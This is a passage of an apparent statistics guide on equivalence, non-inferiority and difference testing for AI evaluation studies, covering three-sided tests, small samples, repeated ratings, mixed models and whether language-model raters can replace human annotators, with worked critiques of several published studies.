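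The difference test corresponds to the 95% interval and the equivalence test to the 90% interval, so using one interval for both can change the result. In the audio study by Stylianou and colleagues, the 90% interval lay within the margin but just excluded zero, so someone using only that interval might call the two models both different and equivalent. The difference test was not significant at the 5% level, so the correct result is "equivalent".

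### Three-sided testing

A significant Mann-Whitney test and a non-significant equivalence test don't together show that the difference is large enough to matter. With 20 raters per group, the improved assistant is rated one point higher, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.6. The data show that it is better, but not whether it is better by more than the one-point margin.

Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, recommend a procedure that tests this directly. It was first developed by the medical statisticians Goeman, Solari and Stijnen, and it adds two tests to TOST, one for whether the difference is below the lower bound and one for whether it is above the upper bound. There are four possible conclusions:

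1. The difference is below the lower bound if the whole 95% interval is.
2. The difference is above the upper bound if the whole 95% interval is.
3. The conditions are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies between the bounds.
4. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The formulas in the paper's section on intervals swap the two confidence levels, but the percentages printed beside them are correct.

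The two added tests use 2.5% each because either can give a false positive when the assistants are truly equivalent. The equivalence test can still use 5%. If the new assistant is truly better by more than the margin, the possible errors are calling the assistants equivalent and calling the new one worse by more than the margin. Either error requires the observed difference to fall at least 1.645 standard errors below the upper bound (a little more in small samples), which happens at most 5% of the time. The researcher therefore gains two possible conclusions without losing power to show equivalence.

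Isager and Fitzgerald illustrate the method with a sales tactic, using a margin of $10,000 in monthly sales per branch and a standard error of $3,000. An estimated rise of $18,000 is above the margin, and a rise of $4,500 is equivalent to no change. A fall of $15,500 is inconclusive because its 95% interval extends to about −$9,600, which is within the margin.

In the running example, the new assistant would have to lead by more than about 2.03 points to be declared better by more than the margin, and the two means would have to be within 0.15 points of each other to show equivalence. Every gap in between is inconclusive, including a gap of 1.5 points, which would be significant in an ordinary difference test.

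They also allow a test against zero alongside the other tests, again without correction, but consider it less interesting when the margin is well justified. It is more useful if the margin might change, for example because a growing company stops caring about small gains.

### From non-inferiority to superiority

A researcher who shows that a new assistant is non-inferior can then test, without correcting for multiple tests, whether it is superior. *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority trials, explains that this works because anything superior must also be non-inferior.

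Suppose both tests use a 2.5% significance level. If the new assistant is worse by the margin or more, any false claim must start with the non-inferiority test wrongly rejecting its null hypothesis. If the new assistant is equal or worse by less than the margin, the non-inferiority claim is true and only the superiority claim can be false. Either way, the chance of a false claim is at most 2.5%. In the running example, the non-inferiority test passes (p = 0.012) and the superiority test fails (p = 0.34), so the researcher can claim only that the new assistant is not worse by a point or more.

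*Through the looking glass* warns that testing for superiority and then for non-inferiority can give results that look contradictory. With 1,000 raters per group, an assistant that scored 0.2 points lower would be significantly worse and also non-inferior with a one-point margin. Both results are correct, but reporting only one would mislead.

After showing non-inferiority, a researcher can test for superiority without a stricter threshold when the study has one new system and one outcome. According to *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration warns about error rates when a trial has several treatments or outcomes. If a new assistant is non-inferior on three scales and the researcher then tests each for superiority at 2.5%, the chance of at least one false claim can reach about 7%. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous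 Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (2023) derives a single stricter threshold for all the tests, based on the number of outcomes, their correlations, the sample sizes and the margins.

### TOST only after a non-significant result

Campbell and Gustafson (2018) proposed running an equivalence test only when the difference test is not significant, in *Conditional equivalence testing*. They intended it as part of a journal policy to reduce publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly significant results.

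Running the equivalence test only after a non-significant difference test doesn't raise the error rates above 5%. A false claim of equivalence requires both a non-significant difference test and a wrong result from TOST, so the sequence can't make such claims more common. But false claims can be common among the studies that reach the second step. Suppose the new assistant is truly a full point better and each group has 20 raters. About 80% of studies find a significant difference and stop. TOST wrongly indicates equivalence in about 5% of all studies, which is a quarter of the 20% that reach it. Readers who see only papers that report an equivalence test after a non-significant result therefore can't assume that just 5% of the equivalence claims are wrong.

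The sequence also can't give the result "different and equivalent". In the table above, the result with 1,000 raters per group would be "different", with no mention that the difference is tiny. A larger study would thus be unable to show equivalence, which is the flaw Schuirmann found in the power approach.

In small studies, running TOST only after a non-significant t-test doesn't change which studies pass TOST. The same data can give a significant t-test and pass TOST with a one-point margin only if the standard error is below about 0.27, which requires at least 33 raters per group when the standard deviation is 1.1. With fewer raters, any study that passes TOST also has a non-significant t-test. The simplest policy is to run and report both tests.

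### When the two tests use different measures

Many studies test for a difference with a Mann-Whitney test and for equivalence with t-tests. The results can conflict because the Mann-Whitney test uses ranks and the t-tests use means. Suppose 30 people rate each of the steady and uneven assistants, with the same proportions as before. Everyone gives the steady one a 4, while 70% give the uneven one a 5 and 30% give it a 1 or a 2.

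| Test | Measure | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney | Ranks | 0.004 | Different |
| Brunner-Munzel | Relative effect | 0.03 | Different |
| Brunner-Munzel TOST, bounds 0.3 and 0.7 | Relative effect | 0.5 | Equivalence not shown |
| Welch's t-test | Means | 1.0 | Difference not shown |
| TOST, bounds ±1 | Means | below 0.001 | Equivalent |

A researcher who reported both the Mann-Whitney test and the t-based TOST would conclude that the assistants are different and equivalent, which normally means that a real difference is too small to matter. Here the mean difference is exactly zero, and the Mann-Whitney test is significant because the uneven assistant gets the higher rating in 70% of pairs.

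The argument that the two claims can't both be false also fails when the tests use different measures. Two sets of ratings can have a relative effect of exactly 0.5 and means a full point apart. It would then be false to claim either that one assistant tends to get higher ratings or that their means are equivalent, and the chance of making at least one of these claims could approach 10%.

The researcher can fix this by using the same measure for both tests. For means, the researcher can run Welch's t-test and the t-based TOST. For the relative effect, the researcher can use the Brunner-Munzel test, comparing the 95% interval with 0.5 to test for a difference and the 90% interval with the equivalence bounds to test for equivalence. In the running example, the result is undetermined on both measures.

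### A dialogue study and a peer-review study

*User Evaluation of a Multi-dimensional Statistical Dialogue System* (Keizer, Dušek and colleagues, 2019) is an early AI example of using both tests together. Keizer and colleagues built four versions of a spoken system that helps people find a restaurant. The baseline used a single component to decide what to say. The other three split this work into the task, feedback about understanding, and social conventions, so that developers could reuse parts of the system for a new subject. Keizer and colleagues expected all four versions to perform alike, which would make the reusable design preferable.

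Crowd workers held 982 conversations, about 246 per version. After each one, they said whether they had found all the information and gave four ratings on a six-point scale. Keizer and colleagues compared the ratings with Mann-Whitney tests, then ran TOST with a threshold of 10%. They don't explain what 10% means for a six-point rating, though a tenth of the distance from 1 to 6 would be half a point. Because the ratings weren't normally distributed, they tested equivalence with Yuen and Dixon's robust t-test, which drops a share of the highest and lowest values from each group before comparing means.

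The study found no significant differences, and all four versions were equivalent on all four ratings, with a largest gap of 0.17 points. Speech-recognition errors were also equivalent across versions, which makes it less likely that noise favored one of them.

The two tests still compare different quantities, since a trimmed mean is neither a rank nor an ordinary mean. In the ten-rater version of the example above, dropping the top and bottom 20% of ratings gives the uneven assistant a mean of 4.5 and the steady one 4.0. Trimming also removes the ratings of some of the unhappiest users, whom a developer may care about most.

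Keizer and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, explaining that they had planned a limited number of comparisons in advance and did not need to test the universal null hypothesis that "nothing is significant". This works for the ratings, where they could claim that every pair was equivalent on every scale, which needs no correction. It works less well for the success measures, where only some pairs passed. The four versions form six pairs, so eight measures require 48 equivalence tests.

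For users' own reports of success, five of the six pairs passed, with p-values of 0.002, 0.006, 0.009, 0.024 and 0.031. Only the first three would pass under Holm's method for six tests. The p-values match a calculation in which the continuity correction, a small adjustment for counts, makes equivalence easier to show, when it should make it harder. Applying the correction in the right direction raises the five p-values to 0.004, 0.011, 0.017, 0.043 and 0.052, so the last pair no longer passes.

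The conclusion that the reusable design "performs equally" is also too broad. The baseline confirmed all of the user's requirements in 57.7% of conversations and the other versions in about 53%. With samples this size, the estimated gap of around five points is too uncertain to show equivalence within 10 points (p is around 0.1 for each of the three versions).

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the conditional sequence instead in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*. They damaged 508 accepted conference papers in different ways, for example by removing details of the methods or adding typos. GPT-4o, rather than people, scored the original and damaged versions. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the paired counterpart of the Mann-Whitney test, to check whether scores had changed. If it was not significant, they used a TOST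 on the mean difference to check whether the scores were equivalent, with margins of ±0.5 for scores from 1 to 4 and ±1.0 for scores from 1 to 10.

The signed-rank test ignores papers whose score didn't change. If 480 papers kept their score, 20 lost a point and 8 gained one, the result would be significant even though the mean fell by only 0.02. Li and colleagues' sequence would label this a decline and never run TOST, which would show equivalence.

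Their results contain such a label. They report that removing details of the methods led to a "significant decrease" in the presentation score and call this a clear violation of the expected behavior. But the mean change in that score is printed as −0.00, so TOST would have passed with a margin of 0.5. The significant result is also doubtful. If scores are whole numbers, a mean change that rounds to zero across 508 papers is a net fall of at most two points, which a signed-rank test could hardly detect. One of the two tables probably contains an error.

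The sequence also labels changes of similar size differently. When GPT-4o reviewed papers with missing methods, its overall score fell by 0.07, which the sequence labeled equivalent. When it summarized other people's reviews with false criticisms added, the overall score rose by 0.06 under one prompt, which the sequence labeled an increase. Both changes are well within the one-point margin.

### Very small groups

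An exact Mann-Whitney test counts the ways to split the ratings into two groups, so with very few ratings the p-value can't be small. It is smallest when every rating in one group is higher than every rating in the other.

| Raters per group | Possible splits | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

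*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that the Mann-Whitney test always gives p above 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total. That is correct for two-sided tests, but a one-sided p can be as low as 1/35 (0.029) with three ratings in one group and four in the other.

Correcting for several outcomes can make significance impossible in a small study. With four raters per group, doubling the smallest possible two-sided p-value to correct for two outcomes gives 0.057. *Effects of spaced k-mers on alignment-free genotyping*, which compares two methods of reading genetic variants, had nine pairs and 24 tests. Its smallest possible corrected p-value was above 0.09, so it reported uncorrected p-values with a warning.

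These limits also apply to the shifted Mann-Whitney version of TOST. Suppose all raters give both assistants a 5 and the margin is one point. With three raters per group, the exact p is 0.05 against each bound. With four raters per group, if one rater gives the new assistant a 4, the larger p is 5/70, or 0.07, and the test does not show equivalence. With five raters per group and one 4, the larger p is 6/252, or 0.02, and the test shows equivalence.

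The normal approximation can reverse these results. In the case with four raters, it gives p = 0.03 instead of 0.07, so a program that uses it would report equivalence when the exact test doesn't. Researchers with only a few raters per group should use exact p-values.

The larger problem is power. The next table assumes normally distributed ratings with a standard deviation of 1.1 and a one-point margin.

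| Raters per group | Difference test, if the true difference is one point | TOST, if there is no true difference | Non-inferiority test, if there is no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4% | 37% |
| 10 | 49% | 26% | 62% |
| 15 | 67% | 57% | 78% |
| 20 | 80% | 76% | 88% |
| 30 | 93% | 93% | 97% |

With ten raters per group, TOST has about 26% power when the standard deviation has to be estimated, compared with about 30% if it were known in advance. With five raters per group, its power is below the 5% error rate. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) gives a case with 180 observations where the margin was so small that the power was exactly zero. TOST is weak only in small samples, since *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* shows that no other test has greater power near the bounds as samples grow.

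Difference tests on small samples are also unstable. *Why is a small sample size not enough?* drew samples of ten from two simulated populations whose means differ by 0.5. The rank-sum test was significant in two of four attempts.

The sample size a Mann-Whitney test needs depends on more than the expected relative effect. *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (Phaibulpanich, 2026) compares two trials with three outcome categories and a relative effect of 0.625. In one, the treatment moves some patients up the scale, and 139 patients are enough for 80% power. In the other, every control patient is in the middle category, the treatment sends patients to one extreme or the other, and the same power takes 235 patients. The usual formula gives about 140 to 150 for both. Ratings of the steady and uneven assistants follow the same pattern as the second trial, so a study of them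 planned with the usual formula would be too small. In the paper's realistic cases, the error was only a few percent.

Happ and colleagues replace the usual formula with one that uses pilot ratings. They create the second group by changing those ratings in a way that an expert considers relevant. For example, adding one point to each of the current assistant's ten ratings gives a relative effect of 0.745. Their formula then gives about 19 raters per group for 80% power, close to the 20 needed for a t-test.

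Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found almost no guidance on choosing tests for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. His evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, partly because his simulations showed that false positives are hardest to control in samples this small without losing power. This cutoff would exclude the running example.

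A tiny study can pass TOST if its few values barely vary, but the result covers only the kind of variation the study sampled. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared conditions using three runs each and a 5% margin. The runs differed only because of randomness on the model's servers, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the conditions would compare on other questions. The paper calls its equivalence claim "suggestive" and recommends a paired test on the 5,000 questions. McNemar's test, one of those it suggests, looks for a difference, so supporting the equivalence claim would also require an equivalence test on the paired data.

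### What to do with an undetermined result

The data in the running example support neither a difference nor equivalence. A researcher should say so and give the estimate, both intervals and the equivalence bounds for one measure. For the relative effect, the report could say that the new assistant got the higher rating in 54.5% of pairs, counting ties as half, with a 95% interval from 27% to 82% and a 90% interval from 32% to 77%. It could add that the study was too small to show a difference or equivalence within bounds of 30% and 70%.

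*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* reports a comparison as undetermined if its main margin of 0.20 and a stricter margin of 0.15, chosen later, give different verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass and the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power. In one replication with 33 observations, these were 0.43 and 0.59 standard deviations. The estimate was close to zero (−0.08), but the paper calls the result inconclusive.

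After an inconclusive result, the next step is usually to collect more data. Isager and Fitzgerald advise continuing the experiment until the result is conclusive, but testing repeatedly at the same threshold raises the error rate. If a researcher gets p = 0.06, doubles the sample and tests again at 5%, the chance of a false equivalence claim can rise to about 8%. Planning two tests from the start and running each at 2.5% keeps that chance at or below 5%.

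*Properties of a confirmatory two-stage adaptive procedure for assessing average bioequivalence* (2022) describes a more efficient two-stage design that combines the evidence from both stages. But when the standard deviations are estimated, it is guaranteed to control the error rate only in large samples. With ten raters per stage, splitting the threshold is safer.

If the original plan allowed for only one analysis of the data, the researcher can run a new study and use the spread of ratings in the first to estimate how many raters the new one needs. For margins as narrow as 0.1 standard deviations, Lakens expects that usually only a meta-analysis, which pools several studies, will have enough power. The researcher can then apply the same equivalence test to the pooled difference and its standard error.

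## Several ratings from the same rater or item

When a study is too small, the cheapest way to get more data is often to have each person rate more outputs. But extra ratings from the same person add less information than ratings from new people. Every test described so far assumes that ratings are independent, and repeated ratings from the same person are not.

Suppose ten people rate the new assistant, ten others rate the current one, and each person scores twenty outputs. Each assistant gets 200 ratings, but some people are lenient and some are harsh. A lenient person's scores all tend to be higher, so a twentieth score from that person gives less information about the assistant than a first score from a new person would.

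### The design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this dependence. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between raters, and also the correlation between two ratings by the same rater. If each rater gives m ratings, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent ratings by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

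With m = 20 and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 200 ratings carry as much information as about 42 independent ones (200 / 4.8). Even an ICC of 0.05 would reduce the effective number of ratings from 200 to about 103.

Suppose the gap between the assistants is still 0.2 points and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, as in the running example.

| | Treated as 200 independent ratings | With the design effect |
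|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 90% interval | 0.02 to 0.38 | −0.22 to 0.62 |
| TOST with bounds ±0.5, p | 0.003 | 0.11 |

The data don't support the uncorrected analysis's conclusion of equivalence within half a point. If the true difference were exactly half a point, that analysis would wrongly find equivalence about 23% of the time instead of 5%. The same mistake produces false discoveries in a difference test but hides real differences in an equivalence test.

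Having each rater score more outputs adds information only up to a limit. With an ICC of 0.2, ten raters can never provide more information than 50 independent ratings, however many outputs they score.

| Raters | Outputs per rater | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |

### Raters and items together

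Ratings of the same output also resemble each other, since several people will mark down a bad answer. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to separate rater and item effects with generalizability theory, which splits the variance of a set of ratings into parts due to items, raters and other conditions. In the simulated data, three human raters each score the same 120 written requests by learners of English on a scale from 0 to 5.

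The variance is 0.871 between requests, 0.145 between raters and 0.391 for everything else. Two ratings of the same request therefore correlate at about 0.62, and two by the same rater at only about 0.10. The smaller correlation matters more here, because each rater gives 120 ratings and each request gets only three. The variance of the overall mean is

0.871/120 + 0.145/3 + 0.391/360 ≈ 0.057

and the raters contribute 85% of it. For a claim about how raters in general would score such requests, the 360 ratings are worth about 25 independent ones.

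Kishore also simulates 7,200 ratings by three AI models, using four wordings of the instructions and running each model five times with each wording. Repeated runs of the same model and wording agree closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94), but this agreement reflects only the variation between runs, which is 6.7% of the total. Disagreement between models about which requests are better accounts for 9.5%. The models' average scores range from 2.41 to 2.97, so replacing one AI judge with another could move a mean by more than half a point, which is as large as many equivalence margins.

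Whether differences between models count as error depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the ratings of this panel of three models, the models are fixed and the differences between them are part of what the score measures. If it is about capable models in general, the three models are a sample, and the uncertainty is much larger. The same choice applies to human raters and to prompts.

### One score per rater

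The simplest remedy is to average each person's twenty ratings and analyse the ten averages per group. With the numbers above, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.54, so the standard error is again 0.24. Welch's t-tests then work as before, with about 18 degrees of freedom and the same bound of half a point.

Other kinds of bounds do change. Half a standard deviation is 0.55 points for single ratings but 0.27 for averages. Bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 on the relative effect allow a gap of about 0.8 points between single ratings and 0.4 between averages, because the distributions of averages overlap less. A researcher who uses such bounds has to say whether the bounds apply to ratings or to raters.

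Averaging each rater's ratings accounts for repeated raters but not for repeated items. If all the raters saw the same twenty outputs, the result may not hold for other outputs.

### Paired ratings

In a paired design, the same people rate both assistants. A harsh rater marks both down, so harshness mostly cancels when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. Tomek and colleagues run TOST for such data as two one-sample t-tests on the differences.

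Suppose that the twenty ratings in the running example came from ten people who each rated both assistants, and that the new assistant's rating minus the current one's was 0 for four people, +1 for three, and +2, −1 and −2 for one each. The mean difference is still 0.2, but the standard error falls from 0.49 to 0.36. The 90% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.86, so the study now shows equivalence within ±1 (p ≈ 0.026), which the unpaired analysis did not (p = 0.06). The gain from pairing depends on the correlation between each person's two ratings, which is 0.47 here, and there would be no gain if the ratings were uncorrelated.

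The rank-based alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. To test equivalence, the researcher subtracts each bound from the differences and runs a one-sided test in the appropriate direction. With a one-point margin, the larger of the two exact p-values is 0.047, so equivalence passes narrowly. The usual version of the test drops zeros, so once the upper bound is subtracted, it ignores the three people whose difference was exactly +1.

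Like the shifted Mann-Whitney test, this one assumes equal steps between categories, and its p-value jumps when the margin crosses a whole number. At the upper bound, the p-value is 0.09 with a margin of 0.99 and 0.008 with a margin of 1.01. The online calculator by Tomek and colleagues offers a paired Brunner-Munzel test, which avoids the subtraction and takes bounds on the relative effect.

A drawback of pairing is that people who see both assistants may compare them directly, and the order may affect their scores. Randomizing the order helps.

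### Linear mixed models

Averaging and pairing handle one kind of repetition at a time. A linear mixed model handles both raters and items, and it tolerates missing ratings. For two assistants that answer the same prompts, the model describes each rating as the sum of:

- an overall mean and the average difference between the assistants;
- the rater's leniency, and how far that rater's preference between the assistants departs from the average;
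- the prompt's difficulty, and how far the difference on that prompt departs from the average;
- leftover noise.

The terms for raters and prompts are random effects, meaning that the model treats them as samples from larger populations. The individual departures from the average difference are random slopes. To show equivalence, the 90% interval for the average difference must lie inside the equivalence bounds. With few raters, the software should use a t distribution with suitably few degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution.

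If every rater scores both assistants on every prompt, the variance of the estimated difference is

(variance of rater slopes) / raters + (variance of prompt slopes) / prompts + 2 × noise / (raters × prompts)

Suppose a study has ten raters and twenty prompts, with standard deviations of 0.4 for the rater slopes and 0.8 for the prompt slopes, and a noise variance of 0.8. The standard error would be 0.24. With unlimited raters it would still be 0.18, and the 90% interval would extend about 0.3 on either side of the estimate. To show equivalence within a quarter of a point, the researcher would therefore need more prompts, however many raters there were.

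Leaving out the prompt slopes would shrink the reported standard error from 0.24 to about 0.16 without any new data. *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?* (2020) includes slopes for both participants and items so that its results generalize over both. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) examines the opposite risk, a loss of power when the model contains random effects whose true variance is zero. Leaving out the slopes is the worse mistake in an equivalence test because it makes equivalence easier to claim.

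*Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives a formula for the number of subjects needed in a difference test when subjects and items are crossed. In an example with 25 items and a target of 90% power, simulated power was between 88% and 90%.

The bound need not apply to a mean. *Efficient and powerful equivalency test on combined mean and variance* (2019) compares two blood-oxygen monitors using repeated measurements on 16 people. Its 3% limit applies to a quantity that combines the average difference with the variability of the differences, so a device can't pass just because readings that are too high for some people cancel readings that are too low for others. The upper end of the mixed model's 90% interval was 2.7%, so the new device passed. A rating study could use a similar quantity if it matters that individual users see no change.

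### Ordinal mixed models

A cumulative link mixed model has the same random effects but treats the ratings as ordered categories. It expresses the difference between two conditions as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a rating at or above any given category change. The equivalence bounds therefore apply to the odds ratio and should be reciprocals, such as 0.8 and 1.25. If half of a rater's scores for the current assistant are 5 or higher, these bounds allow that share to shift to anywhere from 44% to 56%. Bounds of 0.5 and 2 would allow 33% to 67%. The model assumes the same odds ratio at every cutoff, so it would badly misdescribe the steady and uneven assistants.

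*Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these analyses to the same ratings. A data management plan tells a research funder how a project will store and share its data. Each of 21 raters, mostly data librarians, read three plans for different projects, one written by people, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Llama 3.3. They rated their satisfaction with each plan's six parts from 1 to 5. One rating was missing, leaving 377.

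The main analysis averaged each rater's six scores for each version. A Friedman test, which ranks the three versions within each rater, found a difference (p < 0.001), and signed-rank tests then compared the versions in pairs. As a check, Zeinali and colleagues fitted a linear and an ordinal mixed model to all 377 ratings.

| Comparison | Signed-rank test on averages, p | Ordinal mixed model, p | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
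|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and human | 0.005 | about 10⁻¹³ | 6.98 (4.22 to 11.57) |
| GPT and Llama | below 0.001 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.13 (5.48 to 15.18) |
| Human and Llama | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.31 (0.83 to 2.06) |

The main analysis is sound for a claim about a difference, but the tiny p-values from the mixed model are not credible, because its only random effect is each rater's general leniency. A rater who dislikes one plan will probably mark down several of its parts, but the model treats the rater's six scores for that plan as independent. It also has no term for the plan, although two or three people rated each one.

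This hardly matters for GPT's lead, which is large in every analysis. It matters for the human and Llama plans, which the paper says "did not differ" based on p = 0.70, without an equivalence test. The 95% interval in the table implies a 90% interval of about 0.89 to 1.92, so the comparison would pass TOST under the ordinal model with bounds of 0.5 and 2. But if a rater's six scores for one plan correlate at 0.5 after accounting for the rater's general leniency, the design effect is 3.5, the interval widens to about 0.64 to 2.7, and the comparison would fail. A random effect for each combination of rater and plan would have let the model estimate this correlation from the data.

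### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster bootstrap draws whole raters with replacement, each with all of their ratings, rather than single ratings as a bootstrap normally does. It recalculates the difference after each draw. The researcher takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of several thousand differences as a 90% interval and checks whether it lies within the bounds. This works for any measure, including the mean, the relative effect and an odds ratio. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* bases its TOST results on a 90% bootstrap interval in this way, using 20,000 draws.

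The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. With ten paired raters, the percentile interval for a mean is about 15% narrower than the t-based one, which again makes it easier to conclude equivalence. Resampling only the raters also treats the prompts as fixed. To generalize to new raters and new prompts, the researcher has to resample both or use a mixed model.

### Can an AI rater replace a human one?

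Some researchers use a language model as the rater to avoid the cost of human raters, and equivalence tests can help decide whether that is acceptable. The quantity tested is then the agreement between raters instead of the difference between two assistants' ratings.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people who rated the same items. They replace one person's ratings with those of GPT-4o mini, recalculate alpha, and repeat this for each person. A small average change in alpha suggests that the model agrees with the group about as well as the people it replaced. They estimate the variability by resampling 40 of 100 items 300 times, then apply TOST to the change in alpha. The margin is the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8.

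They tried this on film ratings from 1 to 5 (MovieLens, 19 people per group) and on three-level judgments of whether politicians' statements were true (PolitiFact, 43 per group). As a control, they replaced people with random labels.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (mean ± SD over ten runs) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
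| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| TOST p, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| TOST p, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

He and colleagues conclude that the model is statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator on MovieLens but not on PolitiFact, and attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking. The table doesn't support that explanation. On PolitiFact, alpha was slightly higher with the model than without it, so the result is inconclusive. Random labels also came closer to passing than the model did.

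The test is insensitive because it replaces only one rater in a large group. With 43 raters, one person takes part in about 5% of the pairs (2/43), so even a useless replacement can lower alpha only a little. On PolitiFact, random labels lowered alpha by 0.008, well inside the margin of 0.034.

The p-values have a more basic problem. The formula for t divides by a standard error that shrinks as the number of bootstrap samples grows. Going from 50 samples to 500 cuts it by about two thirds, although the raters and items are the same. This is the same kind of mistake as counting 200 ratings as independent, and drawing more samples makes it worse. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose. The standard deviation of the bootstrap differences already estimates the standard error, so the formula should not divide it by the square root of the number of samples. The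 reported p-values are also averages over ten runs, and one run with a tiny margin can dominate the average.

*AltRA-Test* corrects the calculation by taking the percentile of the bootstrap differences directly. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. It tests only for non-inferiority. Its simulations show that such a test stops being informative when human agreement is low. A model that assigned random labels never passed when agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. The paper advises using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on MovieLens is right at that minimum, and agreement on PolitiFact is half that.

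*AltRA-Test* builds on an earlier test from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), which leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters. The model is accepted as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. The paper recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. This is also a non-inferiority test, but users sometimes report its result as a stronger finding. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) had three people and a model label 29 samples, found perfect agreement, and described the model as "statistically indistinguishable" from the annotators. Zero disagreements in 29 samples is still consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%.

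If the method of He and colleagues were corrected and a model passed, the result would support only the claim that replacing one person in such a group with this model, under this prompt, changes the group's agreement by less than the margin. It would not show that the model's ratings are correct. Nor would it show that the model could replace the whole group, because ten copies of one model share its mistakes and so are closer to one rater than to ten. A model that passes against the whole pool of raters may still fail against some groups within it. On a set of conversations rated for safety, *AltRA-Test* found four models that passed against all 123 raters together, but only one that passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

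Agreement can also hide differences that matter for comparing systems. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out that raters who correlate equally well with a criterion can differ in severity and in how much an overall impression affects their detailed scores. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found that language models differed from people in severity and in their use of the scale when rating hate speech. In Kishore's simulated data, the AI and human means were almost identical and would easily pass an equivalence test. But the AI scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human scores for each standard deviation of extra length, a bias that the agreement measures did not detect and that would favor an assistant that wrote longer answers.

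A developer comparing two assistants needs to know whether AI raters find the same gap between them as people do. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes applying TOST to the effect measured by the model minus the effect measured by people, with a typical margin of 0.05 standard deviations. Even with unlimited AI ratings and no true discrepancy, 80% power at this margin would require about 6,850 independent human ratings per assistant, far more than most developers would collect if they had no AI rater.
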